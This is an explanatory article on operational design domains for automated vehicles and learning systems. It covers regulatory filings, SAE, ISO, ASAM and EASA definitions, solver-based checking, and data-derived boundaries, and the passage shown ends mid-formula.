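# Operational design domains and competence envelopes for learning systems

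## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate, as declared by its developer. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions are mostly places, roads, speeds, hours and weather. Engineers now apply it to trains, mobile robots and other machines. Many of these machines contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

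Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, files its ODD with California's regulators. In *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), Waymo says its taxis can operate on freeways, city streets and rural roads, and in parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. It does not allow driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. The ODD also includes a map of the permitted area. CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged this area on 21 November 2025. It grew from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and most of the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo's entries for roads, speeds, weather and hours did not change.

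Other companies have defined narrower domains. According to an older copy of California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, WeRide could test in San Jose and Santa Clara during the day, at up to 50 mph, in light rain or similar weather at worst. Zoox could test at any hour, but only at up to 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in San Francisco.

### The definition, and what it is for

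The most widely copied definition comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

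A feature has one ODD, however many variables define it, and every variable has to be within its limits. Even at 20 mph on the base, the military vehicle is outside its ODD at midnight. Standards bodies have since written taxonomies of these variables and formats for recording them so that companies can share and compare ODDs, as ASAM, an automotive standards association, explains.

*Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, extends the definition from cars to any AI system. For a mobile robot, the relevant condition may be that no people are in the work area. The article also notes that the narrower the domain, the more a developer can automate today. Driverless subway trains and robots in safety cages already run without human help, while machines in open surroundings mostly still need a person watching or have to move very slowly.

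By declaring an ODD, a developer limits its safety claims, the testing it has to do and where anyone may use the system. California's deployment rules are a legal example. The state released them on 28 April 2026, and some provisions take effect later than others, as FreightWaves reported in *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker of ordinary passenger vehicles must first drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". A maker of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It names the ODD, certifies that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot operate autonomously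 outside it, and explains how they react if they end up there anyway. If a maker of ordinary passenger vehicles later applies to amend the operating parameters in its permit, it must test for another 25,000 miles.

The 50,000 miles are a total, and the article sets no separate quota for fog or for night driving. Any requirement to drive enough of them on foggy nights therefore comes mainly from the word "throughout", although the department can ask for more information.

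### Domain, boundary and present moment

It is easy to run together the world a system works in and the developer's description of it. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions a system will actually meet where people use it. For a taxi in San Francisco that means fog and steep hills, and also street fairs, burst water mains and whatever kind of scooter goes on sale next year. Nobody could write all of it down. The ODD is the part that the developer has declared. (Usage varies. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, sometimes has "operational domain" where SAE International would write ODD.)

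The *current operating condition* is narrower than either. It is the value of each ODD variable at a given moment: nine in the evening, a 25 mph street, thick fog, dry asphalt. Software or a person has to compare these values with the declared limits while the car is moving. For a system restricted to freeways in daytime and good weather, the National Academies describe a detector that gets the car's position from satellite navigation and uses a camera to judge the light and check for fog. If the camera software is a learned component, it will make errors, and so will the detector.

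Comparing current conditions with the ODD also takes some judgement, because conditions can change briefly. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using its map and the car ahead until they return. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature asks the human to take over. SAE does not necessarily count the first gap as an exit from the ODD, and leaves the system to determine when a change in conditions requires a response. The designer must therefore still judge how long a lapse the system can tolerate, even when the ODD contains a written limit such as "visible lane lines".

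### What happens at the edge

The *fallback* is what the system or a person does once the car has left its ODD or had a serious breakdown. Who performs it depends on the level of automation, which SAE International counts from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person has to stay ready to take over. When the car is about to leave its ODD, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or brings the car to a stop. At Level 4 the system has to be able to perform the fallback itself, even if the only person on board is asleep.

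A fallback by the system ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle that has a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the current lane can also qualify. "Minimal" has to mean the least risk available under the circumstances, since a car stopped in a live freeway lane is still in some danger.

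SAE also allows a system to operate outside its ODD temporarily while it carries out the fallback. For example, a taxi that is not allowed to drive in snow may have to do so to reach the kerb when a snowstorm starts suddenly. Its developer therefore needs some evidence that the fallback works in conditions just beyond the ODD's boundary.

People most often forget the ODD when they discuss levels of automation. "Level 4" means that no human needs to supervise the system or perform the fallback, but it doesn't specify where the system can operate. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been Level 4 by SAE's definitions for decades. They follow a fixed route, barriers keep everyone else out, and weather has little effect on them. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer, despite the lower number. SAE therefore requires both the level and the ODD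 to describe any feature from Level 1 to Level 4, and calls the pair a usage specification. Only Level 5 has no ODD limits.

Manufacturers assign the level according to what they meant to build, so a manufacturer that gives both a level and an ODD has still stated only its intentions. SAE acknowledges that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A Level 5 feature that meets one road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A company that announces "Level 4" without giving an ODD has made no claim that anyone could check.

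### Why learned components make the boundary harder to find

The flight envelope is an older boundary of a similar kind. It is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can safely fly, and much of it follows from physics. In steady level flight the wings have to lift the aircraft's weight *W*, and lift grows with air density *ρ*, wing area *S* and the square of the speed. The lowest possible speed is therefore √(2*W* / *ρSC*), where *C* is the largest lift coefficient the wing can reach before it stalls. Engineers can measure *C* in a wind tunnel, calculate the boundary and have a test pilot check points along it. A learned component has no such equation. Its specification, as the National Academies put it, is its data, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the component behaving smoothly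 between examples, which some learning algorithms do not readily guarantee. Formal methods can prove narrow properties but do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. A driverless car has both kinds of limit. Engineers can calculate its stopping distance on ice from the friction of the road, but they have to test whether its cameras will pick out a cyclist in freezing fog.

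A component's training data are the examples it learns from. For a component that recognises objects, these are typically images in which a person has drawn a box around each object and labelled it. The component learns whatever pattern in the images predicts the labels, which may not be the pattern its makers had in mind. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background, so it could look competent as long as the bears were in snow.

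*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use. It can occur because the training data did not adequately cover part of the ODD; a model that learned stop signs from clear images will struggle with signs in extreme conditions. It can also occur because the developer trained the system on simulated scenes, often for lack of real examples of rare and dangerous events, and the simulation differs from the street. A third cause is a change in how common certain cases are. Learning algorithms keep the overall error rate low by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so performance falls if the rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

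A model's overall error rate can depend heavily on how often it meets each condition in its ODD. Suppose the ODD includes both clear weather and fog, and the model misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 5% of its encounters happen in fog, it misses about 2% of pedestrians overall. On a coast where 30% of encounters happen in fog, the same model misses 6.7%.

An error rate also requires an *evaluator*, which is the person, test or program that judges an output, together with the standard it applies. Whether a system succeeds can depend on the choice of evaluator, as in an example SAE uses to explain remote assistance. A driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A human at a remote desk looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An evaluator that counts collisions would call this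 a success, but one that counts trips completed without help would call it a failure. The National Academies recommend that the team that verifies a system be separate from the teams that specify and build it, and that it draw up its own requirements for test data.

### Declared conditions and actual competence

The definition of an ODD does not require the declared boundary to match the model's competence envelope, meaning what the model can do. A developer can declare a condition in which the model performs badly. For example, adding fog to an ODD is much quicker than gathering enough foggy scenes to train and test on. An ODD also cannot list everything a system might encounter within the declared conditions. The National Academies stress that a system on open roads will meet novel objects and vehicles even when every declared condition holds.

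A model can also perform well in conditions outside its declared ODD. SAE International notes that the limits of an ODD may reflect business considerations such as revenue potential, with no technical reason behind them. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new places, although it still validates the system in each new area before sending out cars without drivers. Between 20 and 22 November 2025, its permitted area expanded to include the streets of Sacramento, but the approval did not change how well the software could drive on them.

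## How the boundary is written down

Waymo's filing rules out driverless trips when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. A regulator can understand that rule, but a computer can't apply it until someone decides how much ice is "widespread". To write an ODD that software can check, a developer first chooses the attributes that matter, such as road type, rain and light, and gives each one a range. The developer then states which combinations of values the system may operate in and writes the result in a machine-readable format. The ranges may come from engineering judgement or from data on how the system performs.

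### Choosing and measuring the attributes

Developers can start from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, the international taxonomy for ODDs, which is a tree of attributes and sub-attributes. Khastgir (2020) had already drawn up a similar tree for the British Standards Institution (BSI), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, numbered PAS 1883. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard.

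Both trees have the same three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, signs and road works. A drawbridge is scenery even though it opens and closes, because its location doesn't change. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle, including its speed. The trees go into some detail (PAS 1883 has five kinds of roundabout, each with or without signals), and developers can add their own branches.

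Under ISO 34503, an ODD that includes a category includes everything in that category unless the developer restricts it. An ODD that lists "rainfall" without a limit includes the heaviest downpour, so the developer of a system for light rain has to write that limit in. Similarly, an ODD that names a city as a zone includes every tunnel and level crossing in the city unless the developer explicitly excludes them.

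ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute. PAS 1883 measures rain in millimetres per hour and suggests bands: light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst beyond that. The developer also has to state the period and area over which rainfall is averaged, since a rain gauge read every minute and a radar pixel several kilometres wide can give very different figures for the same shower. PAS 1883 defines day as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between, so a lamplit street after dark, at around 10 lux, is not "night".

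### Stating which combinations count

Some limits depend on others. ISO's example is a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. (PAS 1883 has the same rule in miles per hour. ISO kept the numbers and changed the unit, so nobody should take them for measured limits.)

A checklist cannot express an exception that depends on a combination of conditions. Khastgir gives an example checklist with "yes" beside motorways, and then a version in structured sentences that ends by excluding motorways in rainfall. Anyone who had only the checklist would conclude that the system could drive on a motorway in the rain.

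A developer also has to decide whether attributes that the ODD doesn't mention are inside the boundary. They are outside it in a *restrictive* ODD and inside it in a *permissive* one. In ASAM's example, a blank ODD allows nothing in restrictive mode and everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the overall default, mainly because the world contains conditions that are missing from the taxonomy. Nobody can specifically design a system for a condition that nobody foresaw, so by SAE International's definition that condition belongs outside the ODD. A restrictive ODD excludes it, while a permissive one leaves its status unclear. Permissive lists are useful for systems with very wide domains, but they make it easy to claim too much. For example, a permissive ODD that leaves out lane width implies that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 metres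 wide.

A purely restrictive ODD would be very long, because the developer would have to list every included sub-attribute. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a mixture for farm machinery. Attributes the developer doesn't mention are excluded, but mentioning an attribute includes all its unmentioned sub-attributes. A developer who writes "tractors" has included every tractor, and has to add a limit such as "under 200 kW" to exclude the more powerful ones. ISO's rule about sub-attributes has much the same effect. The mixture saves a lot of writing, but carelessly naming a broad attribute can include dozens of conditions the developer didn't intend.

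### A format for machines

ISO 34503 uses structured natural language and is mainly for human readers, while ASAM designed OpenODD mainly for computers. An OpenODD description has to be measurable, so that software can compare each limit with a reading in a known unit, and exchangeable, so that a manufacturer can send it to a test company or a regulator. It also has to be searchable and extensible, and people have to be able to read it because the regulator who approves an ODD may not be a programmer. ASAM (2025) lists version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, as the current version. Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in ASAM's language for test scenarios or in YAML, a plain-text format made of indented names and values, and can convert between these forms.

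ASAM also asks for a binary boundary in its earlier concept paper. Every situation must be either inside or outside the ODD, so the developer has to assign doubtful cases to one side. An ODD then works like a database query that returns all the permitted situations.

With binary boundaries, a program can compare two ODDs. ASAM gives the example of a city where vehicles will meet dense traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, cyclists, fog and snow. A car's ODD allows medium traffic, no cyclists, and only sun or rain, and its top speed is 50 km/h. ASAM concludes that the car may not drive itself in this city. The speed difference doesn't rule the car out, because it has to cope with traffic moving at 60 km/h but doesn't have to drive that fast. A program that only compared 50 with 60 would wrongly report a conflict over speed.

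ISO calls the conditions at the place of deployment, here the city, the "target operational domain". Its explanation of how this relates to the ODD is hard to follow. ISO says a target domain will "often" contain the ODD, but that "in general" the ODD of any system operating there should contain the target domain. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) blames ambiguous terms for many misunderstandings about ODDs and proposes a mathematical model instead.

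Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that rejects invalid entries automatically. In their template, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the default is 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so a developer must choose right-hand or left-hand traffic to produce an ODD. They advise developers to set safety-critical values explicitly, which is sensible because a developer who leaves a default in place has declared a value without thinking about it.

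### An ODD is not a scenario

An ODD describes operating conditions, and a *scenario* adds behaviour. ASAM's example of an ODD includes divided single-lane roads, a T-junction and passenger cars. In one scenario within that ODD, a car might pull out of the side road just as the automated vehicle arrives. In another, the same car might wait. A system can handle one of these scenarios and crash in the other, even though the ODD is the same.

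Engineers need both the ODD and scenarios for testing. ISO has them build a scenario by picking a set of conditions within the ODD, then adding the behaviour of other road users and the behaviour they want from the automated vehicle. They can then sort scenarios into those inside the ODD, those outside it and those on the boundary. They need some from outside to check that the system does not switch on where its designers did not intend it to work. Coverage is how much of the ODD a set of scenarios reaches.

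### Five attributes and one rule

Take an imaginary delivery van whose developer has declared five attributes and one conditional rule. The table compares them with two current operating conditions.

| Attribute | Declared limit | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Distributor or local road | Local road | Local road |
| Speed | 0 to 50 km/h | 28 km/h | 42 km/h |
| Rain rate, averaged over one minute | 0 to 7.6 mm/h | 4 mm/h | 4 mm/h |
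| Light | At least 1 lux | 300 lux | 300 lux |
| Construction | No road works | None | None |
| Rule | At 2.5 mm/h or more, at most 30 km/h | Met | Broken |

Write *v* for speed, *r* for rain rate and *L* for light. The van is inside its ODD when the following formula is true:

(road is distributor or local) and (0 ≤ *v* ≤ 50) and (0 ≤ *r* ≤ 7.6) and (*L* ≥ 1) and (no road works) and (*r* < 2.5 or *v* ≤ 30)

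The last bracket is the rain rule, "If it rains at 2.5 mm/h or more, drive at 30 km/h or less." The van breaks this rule only when the rain is that heavy and it is going faster than 30 km/h, so the rule can be written as "the rain is below 2.5 mm/h or the van is going at 30 km/h or less."

Condition A makes every bracket true. In condition B, each of the five values is within its own range, so the van would pass a checklist, but *r* is 4 and *v* is 42, which makes the last bracket false and puts the van outside its ODD. On a graph of speed against rain rate, the five separate limits allow a rectangle, and the rule excludes one corner, about 27% of the area.

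Speed is the only one of the five that the van controls directly. In condition B it can return to its ODD by slowing to 30 km/h, without a fallback. But it can't slow down instantly, so a van doing 45 km/h when a shower starts will break the rule for a few seconds no matter how well it drives. The developer can allow for this by adding a time limit. ISO gives the example of an ODD that includes heavy rain for up to two minutes.

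### Checking the specification with a solver

A person can check the formula by hand when there are five attributes, but with hundreds, engineers can use a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula is satisfiable if such values exist and unsatisfiable otherwise. Solvers need their input in a formal language, and translating an ODD by hand is slow and error-prone. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs from YAML automatically and runs the solver Z3 on the result.

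The VeriODD example is a parking assistant whose ODD has three blocks. The first block lists supported conditions: the parking space is longer than 12 metres and lies on a curve. The second lists unsupported conditions: the surface has a puddle or snow, and the space is on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The third block requires the first to be true and the second to be false. VeriODD turns each block into a logical function and each measured value into a statement that the solver must treat as true.

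An engineer can then run two checks. The first leaves out the current operating condition and tests whether any set of conditions would satisfy the ODD. The second adds the current values and tests whether they satisfy it. Rafie and colleagues try a 13-metre space on a curve, on a snow-covered shoulder. The first check passes, but adding these values makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the car is outside its ODD. An engineer who ran only the first check would miss this.

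The consistency check can miss conflicts between rules because it only tests whether at least one set of conditions satisfies the ODD. Suppose the van's developer adds a minimum speed of 40 km/h on distributor roads, so that the van doesn't hold up traffic. The rain rule sets a maximum of 30 km/h in moderate rain, so no speed is acceptable on a distributor road in those conditions. The solver still finds the ODD consistent, because many conditions on local roads satisfy it. To find the gap, the engineer has to set the road type and rain rate to those values and run the solver again.

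A rule can also be consistent but wrong. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, a car may drive at up to 80 km/h normally and up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. One of the paper's two draft notations expresses this correctly. In the other, one line forbids high speeds in heavy fog, but the next allows low speeds "except when" there is heavy fog. Read literally, these lines forbid the car from driving in heavy fog at all. A solver would find no contradiction, and only someone who knew what the drafters wanted would notice the error.

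The second check can pass even when a reading is missing, because satisfiable means only that *some* values would work. If the parking assistant has no reading for the surface, the solver can set that value to dry, and the condition passes. To be safe, an engineer should also test whether the car could be outside its ODD given the readings it does have. In this case it could, because the shoulder might be under snow.

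Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that compare VeriODD's translations with the expected output. They also timed the tool on between 10 and 5,000 current conditions, using one ODD with six variables and one with 1,000. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of conditions. These results are good evidence that the translator works and that checking many situations is practical. They are weaker evidence about large ODDs in industry, because the timing covers only two ODDs and the results depend heavily on how an ODD's rules interact. Rafie and colleagues report that the tool also worked on a car manufacturer's own material, but a confidentiality agreement keeps that material private. They have not yet fully aligned the tool with the latest OpenODD format.

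### Where written boundaries break

A solver can only work with the definitions it gets, and even published examples contain poor ones. PAS 1883 includes the ODD of a real off-road trial in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but gives no figure. The version written out in sentences omits the depth limit and allows both. Another example in the same annex allows only bends with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m", which is two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a *curvature* of 1/500 per metre, so that no bend is tighter than a circle with a 500-metre radius. A human reader will probably guess this, but a program would exclude every bend that a car could drive round.

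Standards and governments also differ on which attributes belong in an ODD. DGITM (2022), the infrastructure and transport directorate of the French government, found that national and international frameworks agreed mostly on fixed surroundings, such as road geometry, but differed on whether visibility and traffic density help define an ODD.

A precise limit is of little use if the vehicle can't measure the quantity. The van's ODD limits rain in millimetres per hour, but the van has cameras and no rain gauge. Khastgir warns that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the intensity at the vehicle may be far above the reported average. Snowfall is hard to measure, so PAS 1883 grades it by how far a person can see and defines snow as heavy when visibility drops below half a kilometre. Khastgir notes that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths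 as the human eye, which includes ordinary cameras but not radar. The van could get its weather data by radio instead, but then its ODD would also have to include a working connection.

A written ODD can also let through conditions that the developer never listed. The parking assistant's example ODD lists only puddles and snow as unsupported surfaces, so a shoulder covered in ice satisfies the condition. The published taxonomies have gaps too, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. ASAM therefore calls an ODD "complete" if it puts every attribute in its chosen taxonomy either inside or outside the boundary.

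A restrictive default solves this problem in the written ODD but not in the van's own checks. Suppose a water main bursts in front of the van on a dry afternoon. PAS 1883 has an attribute for flooded roads, but the van's developer didn't include it, so the flooded street is outside the ODD and the developer never claimed that the van could handle it. But the van checks only road type, speed, rain, light and construction. All five are within their limits, so the formula is true and the van drives into the water.

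## From operating conditions to the data a model sees

The van's developer could add flooding to the list of attributes, but that would correct only the written boundary. The learned component that detects pedestrians receives a grid of numbers from a camera, not a description such as "local road, 4 mm/h of rain, 300 lux", and two scenes that fit the same description can produce very different grids.

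Distance is the simplest example. A person of height *H* standing *d* metres away is about *fH*/*d* pixels tall in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, someone 1.6 metres tall and 40 metres away is 40 pixels tall. If the developer switches to a camera with half the resolution, the same person is only 20 pixels tall, and a network trained on larger figures may miss her even though the ODD is unchanged.

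Weather is harder to convert into image properties. Rain at 4 mm/h can appear as streaks, drops on the lens or glare from wet asphalt, depending on the exposure time and whether a wiper has just passed. Mud on the lens can blur the image just as badly on a dry day. The developer therefore needs to describe the data the network has to handle, as well as the operating conditions, and record how the two descriptions relate.

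### EASA's two levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both descriptions in its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. One describes the whole system, such as a landing aid with its cameras, computers and displays. The other describes the *AI/ML constituent*, the part of the system that contains the learned model. EASA's terms may confuse readers from the car industry, because it calls the system-level description the "operational domain", which is roughly what SAE International means by an ODD, and uses "ODD" for the description of the constituent.

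Aircraft makers already record the conditions in which a product has to work. EASA considers this practice too informal for systems that learn and too coarse for collecting training data. Developers are supposed to use the constituent ODD to select, collect and prepare data, and later to monitor the data received in operation.

Both descriptions are used in what EASA calls *learning assurance*. Developers of conventional aircraft software work from requirements and check the design against them. This is difficult for a network whose behaviour comes from examples, so EASA extends the method. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It also has to show that the constituent performs as required, including on new data.

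*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the objectives that apply at each level. The developer has to describe the system-level domain, with its limitations and assumptions, in a *concept of operations*, which describes the system from its users' point of view. For the constituent, the developer has to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to any corresponding system-level parameters. Subject experts then review the parameters for correctness and completeness. EASA leaves the choice of tools and methods to the developer.

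Issue 02 of the guidance, the latest final edition, dates from March 2024, and the proposed Issue 03 dates from 3 June 2026, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a regional aviation conference. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may work with no human present, according to EASA's (2026) call for comments, open until 12 August. An unsigned essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft keeps both levels and treats them as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred inside the declared conditions. Neither edition is binding. EASA is writing formal rules separately, and its outline of that task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, gives Issue 02 as the basis.

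### Sorting data around a flight envelope

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides the parameters that a constituent ODD could contain into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature and wind, and for a camera they include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the component must still work after a failure, such as a broken sensor or control surface. Each parameter has a range and, where it matters, a distribution showing how often each value occurs.

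The aircraft's domain then passes down through the design. The constituent gets part of it, and the model inside the constituent may get a smaller part still, because the constituent also contains ordinary software that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. (Engineers can also make the model's ODD larger than it needs to be, for robustness.)

Their example is an imaginary component for take-off with two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from take-offs below sea level to train the model, so the model's own ODD starts at sea level. At an airport below sea level, the surrounding software has to keep the data away from the model and switch to another function.

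Kaakai and colleagues sort data points by where they lie relative to an ODD. The examples here are for the model, whose ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Position | Example | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Interior of the ODD | An ordinary take-off | Good performance on new data as well as training data, and another function to switch to where the model is weak |
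| Edge case | Boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Extra training data near the limit, and monitoring of extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | A vertex of the ODD that the system is meant to handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level | As for edge cases |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | A filter in front of the model, and later analysis in case the ODD should include the point |
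| Infeasible corner case (a kind of outlier) | A combination of limits that should not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | As for other outliers |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD because of a data error | 20,000 feet turned into 2,000 | Comparison with an independent input |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | A search for missing parameters during design, and checks on the output |

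These meanings are narrower than the everyday ones. Engineers often call any odd situation an edge case, but here the term depends on the exact boundary. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose lower altitude limit is 1,300 feet below sea level. A team that tested only the constituent's limits would miss one of the model's. The definition of a corner case is too broad, since it requires "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case. The paper treats the categories as separate, and its examples of corner cases have two parameters at their limits.

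Inliers are dangerous because they are wrong values that look normal. For example, a scaling error can turn 20,000 feet into 2,000, and the model then responds as it should at 2,000 feet. A second sensor without the same error would reveal the discrepancy.

The novelty example depends on temperature, which the ODD leaves out. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. An aircraft that should register Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet registers 0.225, and the model responds as it would to an ordinary 0.225. These numbers are only illustrative, since the absolute temperature would have to rise by almost 80% for temperature alone to have this effect at a constant airspeed. The van in the flooded street has the same problem.

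Kaakai and colleagues doubt that a runtime monitor can catch novelty data. They argue that if engineers knew how to detect the condition behind it, they would already have made that condition an ODD parameter. An output check can help if the response is outside the permitted range, but engineers have to do most of the work during design. Data from service can also show that an ODD is too small. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed a limit of Mach 0.4 on take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or somebody missed a requirement and the limit should be nearer 0.5.

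The scheme is useful for asking what could go wrong with each kind of input, but the evidence for it is still limited. Kaakai and colleagues say its validation relies largely on agreement within the industry committees developing an aviation standard, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026. Kaakai and colleagues also call their lists of safeguards incomplete and note that aviation standards did not yet include a process for verifying coverage of a constituent ODD.

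### Two tables for a collision-avoidance system

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) offer a procedure for writing down the two levels. The developer starts with the concept of operations, extracts the system-level domain from it, and breaks the system into functions to identify which ones learned components will perform. Each learned component then gets its own ODD.

For the system level, they adapt ISO 34503's tabular format. Each row has an attribute, its place in the taxonomy, a value, a unit and a qualifier that includes or excludes it. They assume that attributes the developer doesn't list have no effect on the system, and the developer has to validate this assumption afterwards. This is closer to a permissive ODD than to the restrictive one ASAM recommends, and a condition like the flooded street could enter the ODD in the same way.

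The constituent's table has two more columns. One records the distribution of each attribute, because an estimate of how well a model generalises is valid only if the data in operation come from the same distribution as the data used to make the estimate. The other records which sensor, if any, supplies the value. The table also has an extra group of attributes for conditions that other parts of the system introduce.

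To fill in this table, the developer classifies each system-level attribute as either a physical range or something that changes how the data are distributed. The developer keeps the attributes that matter for the component's function and converts them into the quantities the component receives. The next step is to add sensor characteristics, such as resolution, noise and mounting position, and check standards and existing datasets for missed attributes. Werner and colleagues admit that the first classification partly depends on the developer's judgement.

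The procedure was tried on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The systems it imitates look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are too large for current certified aircraft hardware to store easily. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables. One network recommends climbing or descending and another recommends turning, so each has its own dataset and ODD.

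The system-level table has 37 rows. It allows altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and up to 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile. It excludes "adverse" weather but gives no figure to define it, so software could not check that row as written.

The ODD for the network that recommends climbing or descending omits absolute altitude, because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. The system-level table doesn't give the largest relevant difference, so the team calculates it from the maximum vertical speed and the time until the aircraft are closest. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, the limit in that table, and the system looks 30 seconds ahead, they can close a gap of 5,000 feet between them, so the training data have to include differences up to that size. Flight rules and route type stay in the constituent's ODD even though they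 are not physical ranges, because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore which encounters are common.

Werner and colleagues report that the resulting ODD is more detailed than others for the same task. The added detail gives data collectors more guidance, but it does not prove that the attributes are the right ones. The procedure also meets only some of EASA's objectives, so a developer could not build a complete assurance case from it alone.

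### Drawing the boundary from the data

Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but they find it much harder to state which values occur together, especially when these depend on something as complicated as weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the boundary from existing records instead. All four researchers also worked on the tabular method.

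The main input is a set of records, each a point *x* with one coordinate per parameter. Someone has to label each record as inside or outside the intended domain. The user also supplies the resolution of the recording equipment, a maximum score for points labelled outside, and the share of valid conditions that the boundary may wrongly exclude.

The program first sets aside some of the inside records for calibration. Among the rest, it merges those that are closer together than the equipment can distinguish, so that an hour of flying in one steady state does not distort the shape. It then centres a bell-shaped function on each remaining record *xᵢ*:

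*αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((*xₖ* − *xᵢₖ*) / *wᵢₖ*)²)

This equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The width *wᵢₖ* in each dimension *k* depends on how close the nearest other record is. Records in crowded regions get wide functions that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones, so a stray point does not claim much territory. The program combines the functions into one score, called the affinity:

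*α*(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*))

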